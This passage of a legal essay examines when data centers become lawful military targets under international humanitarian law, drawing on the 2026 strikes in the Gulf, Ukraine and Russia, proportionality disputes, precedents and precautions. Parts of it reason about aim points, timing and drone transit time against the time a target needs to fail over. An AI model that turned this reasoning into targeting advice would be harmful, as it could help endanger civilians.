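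Iran's later threats focused on companies. On March 11, the Tasnim news agency listed around 30 sites linked to Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle. It said American companies that had supplied technology to the Israeli military were legitimate targets, SMEX reports. At the end of March, state media threatened a longer list of firms that included Apple, Intel and HP, according to Georgia Tech. A company's past supply of technology to the Israeli military does not show how its Dubai office or Bahrain data center is being used now. Some of the listed sites may have had military uses, but Iran would have to show this for each one.

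### Russia's explanation

Russia's defense ministry made a more specific claim on September 27, saying that Omega Telecom's and Kyivstar's data centers in Kyiv had provided high-speed internet to the Ukrainian armed forces, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). This is the right kind of justification because it names the buildings and describes what they were doing. Military communications are a classic target. If commanders were sending orders or drone video through these sites, both conditions of Article 52(2) could well be met.

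The ministry's statement gives no evidence, however, and does not specify what the soldiers were using the internet for. The ministry said that the strikes had disrupted services used by military personnel and forced them into a "digital detox", which could mean only that soldiers can no longer watch videos or message their families. Almost any internet provider in a country at war has soldiers among its customers, so their private browsing cannot be enough to make its data centers lawful targets.

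The statement also covers only those two data centers, so Russia would need separate grounds for its strikes in the preceding days on the Datagroup and Cosmonova sites.

### Ukraine's explanation and the law on reprisals

Kyiv describes its strikes on Yandex as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications sites, according to DIESL. Any strike that answers an earlier one is retaliation in the everyday sense, but a reprisal in law is an otherwise illegal act that a state commits to make its enemy stop breaking the law. States that accept reprisals traditionally require a warning, a response proportionate to the enemy's violation, and an end to the reprisal once the enemy complies.

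Article 52(1) of the Protocol bans reprisals against civilian objects. The ban binds both Russia and Ukraine, even if Russia's strikes were illegal. Some states kept an exception when they joined. The United Kingdom, for example, reserved the right to respond in kind to serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians, but only to make the enemy stop such attacks. Russia and Ukraine made no such reservation.

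The law is less settled for states outside the Protocol, such as Iran. The ICRC's study of customary law found it hard to conclude that custom already bans all reprisals against civilians during hostilities, but also hard to maintain that a right to such reprisals still exists. Even under the older rules, a reprisal has to be directed at the state that broke the law, so Iran could not lawfully bomb the Emirates or Bahrain in reprisal for unlawful American or Israeli attacks unless the country it bombed shared responsibility for them.

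The legal question is whether Ukraine had evidence of military use at each of the three Yandex sites. If the sites were military objectives, Ukraine's motive does not matter.

The most directly relevant legal analysis is *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (2026), in which law professors Marko Milanovic and Michael Schmitt examine four legal questions raised by the Russian and Ukrainian attacks. ANNA News, a pro-Russian outlet, reports them as saying that the Ukrainian strikes may conflict with the law because Ukraine has not presented confirmation that the sites had military uses. In its headline, the outlet goes further and declares that Ukraine is violating international law.

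A lack of public evidence does not show whether a data center was a lawful target. A government must have good information before it attacks, but it does not have to publish that information, and doing so might expose a spy or an intercepted channel. Without published evidence, outsiders have no reason to accept Ukraine's claim or Russia's on trust. Kyiv has presented the Yandex strikes mainly as retaliation, which gives outsiders even less to assess than Russia's statement about internet service.

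### Whether data centers should be off limits

The digital rights group SMEX says data centers "should not be considered lawful targets under international humanitarian law". It also wants governments and companies to take precautions so that data centers "do not become lawful targets". The second statement implies that the law allows attacks on some data centers, and the group quotes Just Security's analysis, which makes the same point.

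Present law does not ban all attacks on data centers. Nothing in Article 52(2) exempts them, and a hall running an army's targeting software can meet both conditions. SMEX's position is more persuasive as a presumption about ordinary commercial data centers, which are civilian objects unless the attacker has good evidence otherwise. The group also believes that the civilian damage from destroying data centers currently far outweighs the military advantage. That may often be true, but proportionality has to be judged for each attack.

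A general ban on attacking data centers would require new law. As a precedent, Article 56 of Additional Protocol I restricts attacks on dams, dikes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, because destroying them could release floodwater or radioactive material. Hospitals also have special protection, but can lose it if a party uses them to harm the enemy. A treaty on data centers would need a similar exception, or armies would have a strong incentive to move their targeting software into the protected buildings. Applying the exception would require checking what was running there, which is already the hardest part of applying the existing law.

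## Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

Attacking a data center that qualifies as a military objective may still be unlawful. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack that may be expected to kill or injure civilians or damage civilian objects to a degree "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

A military advantage hinders the enemy's operations or improves the attacker's own, according to Just Security. The ICRC reads "concrete and direct" to mean that the advantage must be substantial and fairly immediate. Stopping an army's targeting software during an offensive would meet that standard, but a hope that outages will slowly weaken the enemy's economy would not.

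The ICRC notes in its report on a 2016 expert meeting that the rules on the conduct of hostilities make no distinction among civilians. Harm to a patient in a neighboring country whose hospital rents servers at the data center therefore also counts when weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

Lawyers judge both the civilian harm and the military advantage by what a reasonable commander could have expected beforehand. If cleaners die in a building that the attacker had good reason to think was empty, their deaths do not make the attack unlawful. An attacker who expects 50 civilian deaths for a trivial gain breaks the rule even if the missile hits nobody. After the first strike in the Emirates, Amazon expected to reconnect the zone within hours, so Iran could plausibly have expected a short outage as well. Anyone planning a similar strike now knows that it can cause damage lasting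 months and destroy records permanently.

Some governments favor a test that is easier on the attacker. Mark Lattimer, director of the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights, writes in *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (Articles of War, 2026) that Israel, and in some cases the United States, now insists that there is no violation without proof of individual intent. Such a test could excuse a commander whose judgment was honest but unreasonable, for instance one who never asked whether hospitals used the site.

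### No number for "excessive"

The law sets no number of civilian deaths that counts as excessive and no formula for weighing deaths against days of delay to an army. Armed forces sometimes set their own thresholds. *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War* (Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, 2025) reports that in the 1999 war over Kosovo, the American commander could approve strikes predicted to kill fewer than 20 civilians, while deadlier ones needed approval from above. That threshold determined who decided, not whether a strike was lawful. Killing 19 civilians to destroy a disused radio mast would be excessive, while killing 25 to destroy a launcher about to fire on a city might not be.

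Weighing civilian harm against military advantage also depends on accurate intelligence. In January 2017, the US-led coalition was watching a building in west Mosul that it believed only ISIS used when three children appeared on the roof. Officers reassessed the building as a weapons factory and decided that the children's possible deaths were proportionate to the gain from destroying it. Hathaway and colleagues report that the building was a family home, so the military advantage the officers expected did not exist.

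### Two views on shared buildings

When military use of one part makes a whole building a military objective, lawyers disagree about whether damage to its civilian parts still counts as civilian harm.

The United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian part of a dual-use building if the attacker cannot hit the military part without damaging the rest. If fighters store weapons in one of 30 apartments, the attacker weighs the expected harm to residents but not the damage to the other 29 homes. Denmark's manual takes the same position, but as a matter of policy it tells Danish forces to count damage to the civilian part when that part has "particular and direct importance to protected persons", according to Michael Schmitt's *Targeting Dual-Use Structures* (Articles of War, 2021).

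The ICRC agrees that the whole building is a military objective. But it counts as civilian harm any damage to the civilian parts, and any harm to civilian use of the parts shared with the military. A bridge that carries both tanks and ambulances is an example of such shared use.

The difference is large for data centers. Under the US and Israeli view, destroying every civilian server in the building would not make a strike disproportionate, because the servers are probably part of the building. There may be an exception for data centers that rent out only space and power, because Israel counts harm to furniture and other civilian property inside a building it attacks. A hospital's own server in a rented rack seems closer to furniture than to part of the building.

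The best argument for the US and Israeli view is the wording of the rule. Proportionality covers damage to civilian objects, and Article 52 defines those as all objects that are not military objectives. Once the ICRC accepts that the building is a military objective, it is hard to see how damage to any part of it can be damage to a civilian object. Schmitt adds that counting the civilian parts could encourage armies to move into large civilian buildings, because buildings with more civilian users would be harder to attack.

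The best argument for the ICRC's view is that, without it, a very small military use could remove all legal weight from a very large civilian one, even though the proportionality rule is meant to prevent civilian losses that far outweigh the military gain. In a data center, one army customer could cancel the legal weight of thousands of civilian customers, none of whom would know it was there. The ICRC's result is more sensible, but its critics are right that the treaty's wording does not easily support it.

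Schmitt proposes that if an attacker can identify the military part of a building and hit it separately, only that part is a military objective and the rest remains civilian. Otherwise, the whole building is the objective. When Israel destroyed Gaza's Al-Jalaa Tower in 2021, which housed the Associated Press and Al Jazeera, it said that Hamas occupied several floors and that it could not bring down those floors alone. If that was true, Schmitt's approach would also treat the whole tower as a military objective.

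One objection is that the law would then restrict armies with precise weapons more than others. Schmitt replies that the duty to take precautions already depends on what an attacker can do. In 2021, Schmitt knew of no state that had adopted the idea.

### Which kinds of harm count

| Result of a strike | Does it count as civilian harm? |
|---|---|
| A technician dies in the blast | Yes |
| A patient dies because the hospital's records are down | Yes, if foreseeable |
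| A neighbor becomes seriously ill from the smoke | Probably |
| Servers used only by civilians burn | Yes for the ICRC; usually no for the United States and Israel |
| The only copy of a clinic's records disappears | Disputed |
| A bank's software stops, with no further consequences | Unsettled |
| People cannot order a taxi | No |

Additional Protocol I does not define "injury". The ICRC report gives reasons to include illness, notably that the law already protects the sick and the wounded equally. The Tallinn Manual, a legal experts' study of how international law applies to cyber operations, treats serious illness and severe mental suffering as injury. The experts at the ICRC's meeting agreed that ordinary stress and fear do not count as injury but debated whether post-traumatic stress disorder does.

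The US manual excludes "mere inconveniences or temporary disruptions to civilian life" from the harm to be weighed. Most of the disruption that Amazon and Yandex users noticed in 2026, such as failed taxi bookings and late deliveries, falls into this category, however many millions of people it affected.

The hardest cases are service failures that are more than an inconvenience but break nothing and hurt nobody. Schmitt argues that losing the use of something is not "damage", though the value of a damaged object can depend on what people used it for. Hathaway and colleagues want states to count the loss of use itself.

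Just Security calls the question unsettled and gives the example of people in Dubai who could not reach their banking data. Their loss of access would count only if it led to physical harm such as severe hunger. By that standard, the harm to the Yandex Pay customer who had no money for food would not count after one missed meal, but might after a week without help.

### Whether data is an object

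An attacker has to weigh the deletion of civilian data only if the data is an "object" or if deleting it leads to some other harm that counts. Schmitt reports in *The Notion of ‘Objects’ during Cyber Operations* that most of the experts who wrote the first Tallinn Manual decided the law had not advanced far enough to treat data as an object.

States disagree about whether data counts as an object, and many have taken no public position. Israel says that only tangible things can be objects, and Denmark's manual says that digital data generally is not one. France announced in 2019 that the principle of distinction protects civilian content such as medical and banking data, and Romania and Costa Rica have since taken similar positions. The ICRC has warned that excluding essential civilian data would leave a serious gap, since deleting it can hurt people more than destroying physical things.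 In *Applicability of the Jus in Bello to Cyber Operations Against Civilian Data*, Wildi (2023) doubts that new law will close the gap soon, because the states most active in cyber operations are unlikely to extend the protection of objects to data.

The dispute over whether data is an object matters less for missile strikes than for hacking, because a missile destroys the drives, which are certainly objects, while a hacker can erase a hospital's archive and leave every machine intact. The value of the drives is still uncertain, since one may cost a few hundred dollars to replace while the cancer scans on it may be irreplaceable. If damage is valued by what people used the object for, as Schmitt suggests, an attacker should weigh the loss of the scans even if data is not an object.

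That solution fails under the US and Israeli view if the drives are part of a building that is a military objective, because damage to them then does not count, whatever their value. A state that holds this view would have to count lost civilian data only if it also accepted that data is an object separate from the drive.

### Indirect effects

Much of the harm from a strike on a data center occurs elsewhere, as when a hospital loses its records. The prevailing view is that attackers must count indirect deaths, injuries and damage if these are foreseeable and not too remote. The US manual accepts this, so a patient's death can count even if the attacking state gives no weight to damage to the servers.

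Croat forces destroyed the Old Bridge in Mostar in 1993. Soldiers used the bridge, but it was also a supply route for Muslim residents on one bank of the river. A trial chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that its destruction made it impossible for those residents to get food and medicine, and that this harm was disproportionate. Schmitt agrees that the chamber was right to consider this harm, because hunger and untreated illness amount to injury. However, the case is a weak precedent because the appeals chamber overturned the convictions for destroying the bridge in 2017, on the grounds that it had been a military target.

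Just Security warns that the indirect effects of a strike on a data center can be hard to foresee, because outsiders can seldom learn which services it hosts. By contrast, anyone who looks at a bridge can see that people need it to cross the river.

Not knowing how a strike will affect civilians does not fully excuse an attacker. Hathaway and colleagues cite the view that attackers must do everything feasible to learn the likely effects on civilians. An attacker that knows enough about a building to find an army's software in it can reasonably be expected to ask who else uses it. The events of 2026 also make some effects easier to foresee, since news reports described failures of payments, glucose monitoring and air raid warnings.

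A strike on a data center could disable air raid warnings in Kyiv, and a resident who misses one could die in a later bombardment. An attacker already planning that bombardment can foresee the death better than anyone, even though it may seem too remote from the strike to count.

### Ten halls, one army

Suppose a data center has ten equal halls in one building. One runs an army's targeting software, and the other nine serve hospitals and payment companies. The halls share power and cooling, and the attacker's only weapon would destroy the whole building. The army is on the offensive and uses the software to process 1,000 targets a day, roughly the rate reported for US forces in Iran. The attacker expects the strike to kill three technicians. The figures for deaths and delays in this example are invented.

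In the first version, nobody has a backup. The army needs ten days to get its software running again, so the strike delays the processing of 10,000 targets. The hospitals lose their only electronic records, and the attacker expects seven patients to die as a result, bringing the total to ten civilian deaths.

Under the US and Israeli view, the attacker weighs ten deaths against a ten-day halt to the enemy's targeting during an offensive, and does not count damage to the nine civilian halls. Most commanders would probably call the strike proportionate.

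Under the ICRC's view, the attacker also has to count nine halls of civilian equipment, the hospitals' lost records and the interrupted payments. The strike would probably be excessive, because some of the civilian loss is permanent and the military gain ends after ten days. However, a commander trying to stop the offensive from overrunning a city could reasonably disagree.

In the second version, everyone has a live copy at another site and is running again ten minutes after the strike. No patient is likely to die, but the three technicians still do, and the strike delays only about seven targets. Three deaths for a ten-minute delay would be excessive under either view, and the ICRC would also count the nine destroyed halls as harm. Alcala and Nasu, who doubt that destroying one of several copies offers a definite military advantage, might say that the building was not a military objective.

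| | No backups | Live copies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Military gain | 10 days' delay, 10,000 targets | 10 minutes' delay, 7 targets |
| Expected deaths in the building | 3 | 3 |
| Expected deaths among patients | 7 | 0 |
| US and Israeli view | Probably lawful | Unlawful |
| ICRC's view | Probably unlawful | Unlawful |

Backups reduce the civilian harm and the military advantage together, but some of the harm remains however good the backups are. Suppose imperfect backups cut every outage to a tenth, from ten days to one, and the expected deaths among patients fall to a tenth as well:

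no backups: (3 + 7) deaths ÷ 10 days = 1 death per day of delay

imperfect backups: (3 + 0.7) deaths ÷ 1 day = 3.7 deaths per day of delay

Better backups usually make a strike on a data center harder to justify, because the attacker gains less while the people in the building face the same danger. A ratio of civilian harm to military advantage illustrates this, although the law does not use one.

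The result changes if only some customers have copies. If the army has a live copy and the hospitals have none, the attacker would cause ten deaths to gain ten minutes, which is excessive on any view. If the hospitals have live copies and the army has none, the attacker would gain ten days by a strike that kills three people and destroys the equipment in nine halls. That strike would probably be lawful even under the ICRC's view.

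If the army keeps a live copy of its data at a second site, an attacker might plan to destroy that site too. That would restore the military advantage, but the hospitals may keep their copies in the same building as the army's. The attacker would then have to include the seven patients in the expected harm again, along with the technicians at both sites.

Under Schmitt's approach, the other nine halls remain civilian objects if each hall is a separate building and the attacker can hit only the army's. If the halls share a building, fire and the loss of shared cooling make it much harder to confine the damage to one hall.

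In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, Moffet and Travers (2026) argue that proportionality is hard to satisfy when a data center used by the military also runs software for transport, electricity or desalination, and conclude that attacks on data centers are generally prohibited. They add that such a strike may break the separate ban on attacking objects that civilians need to survive. Their conclusion is persuasive for a site that controls a desert city's water supply, but it is too broad as a general rule. The expected civilian harm would be much smaller if the site hosted an army's targeting software alongside video games and advertising.

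### Iraq's power grid in 1991

No court has decided whether a strike on a data center was proportionate, so the closest precedents involve other infrastructure that armies and civilians share. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition bombed Iraq's electricity system, which supplied the armed forces as well as water pumps, sewage plants and hospitals. Waterborne disease spread afterward.

Estimates of the deaths vary widely and are disputed. The demographer Beth Daponte estimated that about 3,500 civilians died from the direct effects of the war and about 111,000 people died from its effects on health later in 1991. A survey published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1992 estimated about 47,000 additional deaths among children under five in the first eight months of 1991. Neither source isolates the effect of the power cuts. Sanctions, other bombing and the suppression of uprisings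 after the war also damaged Iraqis' health, and researchers disagree about how many deaths to attribute to each cause.

If the loss of electricity caused even a tenth of the 111,000 deaths that Daponte estimated, it killed about 11,000 people, three times as many as the war killed directly. Planners today cannot argue that such deaths are unforeseeable, as planners in 1991 might have.

The comparison with data centers has limits, because a power cut stops water pumps directly, whereas the loss of a data center usually leaves them running unless the center hosts the software that controls them. Similarly, hospitals can often switch to paper when their computers fail, but they need electricity to run ventilators.

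### Serbian state television in 1999

On April 23, 1999, NATO bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade, killing about 16 people. NATO said the station was part of the Serbian military's communications network, but officials also complained about its propaganda. The station was back on the air within hours.

A committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor examined the attack in 2000. It thought stopping propaganda would probably not offer a concrete and direct military advantage. It considered the number of deaths high but not clearly disproportionate if the station was a lawful target because of its role in military communications. The committee recommended no investigation. Amnesty International called the bombing a war crime.

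The case resembles the ten-hall example with live copies, because people died in the building and the service soon resumed elsewhere. The committee was more lenient partly because it weighed the bombing as one of several strikes on a whole communications network. An attacker could make the same argument about a cloud region, but would then have to show that the whole region mattered to the enemy's army and count the civilian harm from every strike.

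### The warrants over Ukraine's grid

In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four Russians over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity system in the winter of 2022–23. The suspects are Sergei Shoigu, defense minister at the time of the strikes, and three senior officers. The charges include directing attacks at civilian objects and causing excessive incidental harm to civilians.

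The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that many of the installations were civilian objects. They added that even where an installation may have been a military objective, the expected civilian harm would have been clearly excessive. The court's statute requires "clearly" excessive harm to convict a person, which is a stricter test than Additional Protocol I sets for finding an attack unlawful. The judges made these findings when issuing warrants, and nobody has yet stood trial on the charges.

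The warrants suggest that attackers cannot defend strikes on shared infrastructure only by citing its military use. But they do not settle the dispute over shared buildings, because the judges could have reached the same result by counting only the people left without heat, water or medical care.

Lattimer's article in Articles of War describes another risk for commanders. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that some apparently disproportionate attacks can be evidence that civilians were the real target. The International Criminal Court has also held that an attack can be directed at civilians even if it also serves a military purpose. If an army repeatedly bombed data centers for very little military gain, a court might therefore conclude that it meant to cut civilians off from the services those centers provide.

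American positions on power grids have been hard to reconcile. Under the US manual, power stations generally qualify as military objectives. In 2022 Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, called Russia's deliberate attacks on Ukraine's civilian grid a war crime, citing excessive harm to civilians. The two positions are compatible if the proportionality rule can prohibit an attack on a power station that qualifies as a military objective. But in 2026 the United States threatened extensive attacks on Iranian power plants and bridges.

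### What the United States bombed in Iraq and Syria

Hathaway and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of how one military treats dual-use objects. They collected the US-led coalition's press releases about airstrikes on ISIS in Iraq and Syria from October 2014 to the end of 2018, then used software and manual checks to extract 32,376 targets from 9,611 entries. They sorted the targets into one purely military category and 14 categories of objects with civilian uses, including homes, water systems, banks, and media and telecom facilities.

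Military personnel, equipment and facilities were the most common targets, but in its releases the coalition also acknowledged many strikes on objects with civilian uses. In Mosul, vehicles and transport infrastructure were the most common of these, followed by homes. The coalition destroyed all five of the city's major bridges.

The press releases never listed a hospital, school or religious site as a target, although reporters on the ground found that strikes had hit all three. The releases usually described a target by its military use. In December 2015 the coalition published a video of what it called a car-bomb factory, which was Qayyarah's main water treatment plant. ISIS stored explosives there, but the plant was still treating water for the town.

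Hathaway and colleagues also used more than 1,300 of the military's assessments of reported civilian casualties, which Khan had obtained through a lawsuit. The assessments showed that the coalition often did not know how civilians used a target. This matters for data centers because a hospital's database is far harder to recognize from the air than a water plant.

The dataset undercounts strikes on shared objects because it takes the military's descriptions at face value. Its categories are also so broad that a truck ISIS had taken over could count as an object with civilian uses simply because trucks normally have them. The numbers therefore can't show how many strikes were disproportionate, and the dataset has no separate category for data centers.

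Hathaway and Revkin propose that whenever states attack an object used by both civilians and the military, they count the loss of its civilian use as civilian harm. They also want states to consider harm that builds up over many attacks. This would matter for data centers because losing one site may do no harm if others can take over its work, but losing a third or fourth could stop a country's payments.

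The article also objects to the term "dual-use", arguing that it has made homes, schools and hospitals seem like acceptable targets. That effect is hard to prove, since armies bombed such places long before the term became common. Alcala and Nasu, in their Lieber Institute article, instead call the concept misleading because it suggests a middle category between military and civilian, when an object that meets the test for a military objective may be attacked even if civilians still use it.

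Dropping the term would not settle how much weight civilian users deserve. Alcala and Nasu discuss whether an attacker may target the building at all, while the proposed reform concerns what the attacker must weigh before destroying it.

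## Precautions by attackers and by those who run or use data centers

Even a proportionate strike is unlawful if the attacker skipped a feasible step that would have spared civilians. In the ten-hall example, where three technicians die, the attacker should have waited until the building was empty if it could have achieved the same result then. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out the attacker's duties, and Article 58 covers what each side must do to protect its own civilians from attack. Customary law imposes largely the same duties on states outside the treaty.

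Most of these duties require only what is feasible. *Principle of precautions*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Estonia, explains that this means what is practically possible in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations. The standard also changes with experience, because anyone planning a strike can now find out how a fire at a cloud site affects a country's payments, which few planners knew in February 2026.

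### Checking the target and limiting the harm

An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. For a data center, verification usually requires information from a spy, a leak or a hack.

The attacker must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. An army with a live copy of its software elsewhere can move out of a data center in ten minutes, while a Shahed drone, at about 180 kilometers an hour, needs over an hour to fly 200 kilometers. The army's software may therefore be gone before the drone arrives. Many such drones fly to fixed coordinates and cannot turn back, so the attacker should make its last check as close to launch as it can.

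The choice of weapon, aim point and timing also affects the harm to civilians. Aiming at the chillers instead of the server halls would usually spare the data. Hitting the substation could have the same effect, but it may also cut off power to nearby homes. Attacking an office building at night would endanger fewer workers than attacking at noon, but it might be worse for a child with diabetes whose sleeping parents rely on an online alarm.

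According to Just Security, states that ignore damage to the civilian halls of a shared building when judging proportionality also ignore it when choosing precautions. They still have to consider technicians, neighbors and any patients who could foreseeably die.

If several military objectives offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. Suppose bombing a data center that runs the enemy's targeting software would halt the targeting for ten days and kill ten civilians, while bombing the headquarters that uses the software would halt it for nine days and kill none. The attacker should bomb the headquarters. If bombing the headquarters would halt the targeting for only one day, the advantages are no longer similar and the rule does not apply. The treaty does not say how similar the advantages must be, and the United States has stressed that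 the duty is not absolute.

### Hacking instead of bombing

A hack can sometimes stop military software without hurting anyone. Just Security suggests that an attacker could cut the enemy's access to intelligence data or disable particular servers. Even a state that gives no weight to damage to civilian servers would have to consider this option to spare the technicians in the building.

An attacker has to hack a data center rather than bomb it only if hacking is feasible, would do less civilian harm and would achieve a similar result. If an army needs the enemy's software offline during a six-hour assault, a reversible hack that lasts that long achieves the same result as a bomb. A hack is not a substitute if the army needs the software offline for ten days and the enemy can restore it by the next morning.

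Commanders often have legitimate military reasons not to rely on hacking. Gaining access can take months, the hack may fail when it is needed, and using a security flaw may reveal it to the enemy. But these reasons do not excuse a commander who never asked whether a hack was possible. An attacker that broke into the network to verify the target will also find it harder to argue that it could not have hacked the software, though reading files is easier than shutting down a system on schedule.

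Malicious code can also spread from an army's virtual servers to a hospital's. CCDCOE therefore advises attackers to study how military and civilian networks connect and to identify systems that serve specially protected places.

### Warnings and Iran's list

Article 57 requires "effective advance warning" of attacks that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". When attackers give no warning, it is usually because they need surprise.

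People can leave a building in minutes, but data takes much longer to move. The South Korean government's G-Drive held 858 terabytes when it burned. Over a 10-gigabit connection, copying that much would take:

858 terabytes × 8 bits ÷ 10 gigabits per second ≈ 8 days

| Notice | What civilians could do | What the army could do |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Leave the building | Switch to a live copy, if it has one |
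| 3 hours | Print medication lists and postpone operations | Copy a two-terabyte AI model to another site |
| 8 days | Copy 858 terabytes of records | Move almost everything, including the servers |

A warning long enough to save a large civilian archive would usually let the army save its software too, so an attacker could plausibly say that circumstances did not permit one. That argument is much weaker for a 15-minute warning. An army could do little in that time unless it already had a live copy of its software elsewhere, in which case it would lose little in the strike even without a warning. The attacker might still object that a warning would alert air defenses.

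On March 11, Iran's Tasnim news agency published a list of dozens of company sites, which it called "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", according to The Intercept (2026). The list appeared ten days after the first strikes on Amazon, so it could not have warned of them. By naming sites, it gave employees a reason to stay away and customers a reason to move their data. But *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) describes the list only as designating sites suitable for targeting, and neither account mentions a time for any attack or an instruction to leave.

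An open-ended threat against dozens of sites is hard to act on, because technicians cannot stay home for the rest of the war. The list therefore looks like a threat rather than an effective warning. A message telling people to leave a particular building by a certain hour would be much closer to an effective warning.

No warning can make a civilian data center a lawful target, and civilians who ignore a warning remain civilians. The law also bans threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians, though it would be hard to prove that this was the purpose of Iran's list.

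### What defenders owe their own civilians

Article 58 requires the parties to a conflict to take three kinds of precaution "to the maximum extent feasible". They must try to move civilians and civilian objects away from military objectives, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary steps to protect civilians under their control. The Tallinn Manual applies these duties to computing by calling on states to separate or otherwise shield civilian data and systems.

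More than one government may have to take precautions. If US forces ran software in an Amazon data center in the Emirates, the US government would decide whether to keep it there, while the Emirati government would control what was built nearby. Amazon, though not a party to the conflict, might be the only one that knew which building ran the software. UNIDIR wants states and companies to agree on who is responsible for what. It leaves open whether feasible precautions include strict physical separation of military and civilian data centers.

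Of the three possible measures Just Security describes, the most protective is for an army to stay out of shared data centers. South Korea keeps sensitive defense documents and operational plans in its own Defense Integrated Data Center, so North Korean hacks of the center in 2017 did not affect civilian data or services. But in a missile attack, a separate military data center would protect civilians only if it were far enough away from them.

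An army that needs a commercial provider can ask for physically separate halls or modules. Amazon offers the US Defense Department self-contained modular data centers for places with little infrastructure. The Intercept reports that Google also sells small ones for use near battlefields or bases. It is not publicly known whether Amazon's Gulf sites had separate military modules. A separate module would do little to protect a hospital's servers in a neighboring hall if a fire could reach both.

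Ordinary cloud security separates customers with access controls and virtual servers, which protect against hacking but not against a missile strike. Hickey and colleagues suggest labeling military work so that a provider can distinguish it from civilian work, or routing it through separate infrastructure. If a provider placed each of an army's 20 jobs at random in one of ten buildings, each building would have about a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of getting none, so on average nearly nine of the ten would do military work. If the provider instead used the labels to keep all 20 jobs in one building, the other nine would remain civilian.

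The least demanding measure is to keep military work away from critical civilian services such as health and banking. In the ten-hall example without backups, moving the hospitals' records to another site would cut the expected deaths from ten to three, though the building would still be a military objective and the attack would become easier to justify. The provider would need to know which customers run critical services, and this can be hard to find out when a hospital buys its software through a contractor.

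Governments can also move civilian data instead of military software. Ukraine did this when it sent its core systems abroad in 2022. A country that normally requires personal data to stay within its borders could allow encrypted backups abroad in wartime.

### The costs of separation

Separating military work from civilian services can deprive an army of computing power. Israel argues that big technology companies give it advanced chips and storage that state-owned data centers alone could not provide. Hickey and colleagues add that many companies cannot yet make this separation, particularly when a government buys an ordinary commercial product.

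An army's own data center also has to be big enough for its busiest days. If an army normally needs 10 megawatts but needs 50 during an offensive, the extra 40 would usually stand idle. At the US average of $11.7 million per megawatt, they would cost $468 million to build.

This objection is stronger for training than for inference. A trillion-parameter model fits in a single rack, so a few army-owned modules could handle much of the daily work. The army could still rent shared capacity for jobs that are unlikely to make a building a target, such as payroll. If it needs more capacity during an offensive, the word "feasible" allows it to use a shared site, but it should then choose one without hospital records.

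A separate military data center is also easier for the enemy to identify and, with fewer civilians at risk, easier to attack lawfully. This is a disadvantage for the army, but Article 58 exists to protect civilians, and the army can hide, bury and defend its own data center as it would any other military site. Buzatu warns that putting military data and models in a shared commercial cloud makes civilian infrastructure a more plausible target and the harm harder to contain. An army that does this transfers part of its own risk to the cloud's other customers, who never agreed to it.

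### Decisions made in peacetime

A data center cannot be relocated during an attack. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) argue in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risks civilians face in war.

On the ICRC's law and policy blog, Gabija Grigaitė makes a similar argument about a new military training area in Lithuania. The armed forces compared seven sites and chose one that reportedly contained only twelve homes and one commercial building. But the ministry's published explanation appears to leave out people living around the site, and it does not mention nearby power, water or medical facilities. Grigaitė accepts the military reasons for the choice, but says the ministry should also have considered and explained the danger to civilians. The law sets no minimum distance from civilians, because the danger depends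 on the likely weapons and the number of people nearby.

Unlike training areas, most data centers are civilian when they open, so it would be unreasonable to keep every commercial data center out of cities because an army might rent space there one day. Governments can better apply the duty when they sign a military cloud contract, because they can still specify which buildings the provider may use. They can also check what is near the proposed site of a new civilian campus. For example, an attack on Al Dhafra Air Base could endanger Stargate UAE even if the campus does no military work.

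### When one side fails in its duties

If an army puts targeting software in a data center that also stores hospital records, the building may become a military objective, but the attacker still has to verify the target, look for less harmful options and weigh the harm to patients. Under Article 51(8) of the Protocol, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties toward civilians. This rule also applies to the defender, so Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers would not excuse Ukraine from protecting civilians who use the same networks as its military.

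León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute told The Intercept that an army's decision to share commercial infrastructure could itself raise legal concerns, especially if it makes a strike more likely or increases the foreseeable harm. The law also forbids using the presence of civilians to shield a military objective, so an army would break that rule if it chose a shared site because the enemy would hesitate to kill the staff. It is less clear that the rule covers an army that uses a hospital's servers as a shield, because the rule protects people, not objects.

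Defenders have less reason than attackers to fear prosecution. The International Criminal Court's statute lists clearly excessive attacks and the use of human shields as war crimes, but it contains no separate crime of failing to keep military and civilian computing apart.

Hickey and colleagues advise companies to publicize the civilian nature of their sites and the harm an attack could cause. Attackers must take this information into account, and publicizing it makes it harder for them to claim they didn't know. Too much detail, however, might show an unscrupulous enemy where a strike would do the most harm. A company could disclose only that a site supports medical care, without naming the hospitals.

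### The people who keep the servers running

Data center employees are normally civilians, even if the building they work in is a military objective. They lose protection from direct attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Hickey and colleagues summarize the ICRC's three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm military operations or protected people or objects. It must cause that harm directly or be part of a coordinated operation that does. Its purpose must also be to help one side and harm the other.

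Data center workers are usually compared to workers in an ammunition factory. The factory is a military objective, but its workers do not take a direct part in hostilities because their work is too far removed from the fighting.

| Work at a data center | Direct part in hostilities? |
|---|---|
| Replacing a failed fan in a hall the army uses | No |
| Maintaining cloud software for all customers | No |
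| Improving a model that identifies military targets, with no particular operation in view | Probably not, but an enemy may disagree |
| Running that model to select targets for tonight's strikes | Probably yes |

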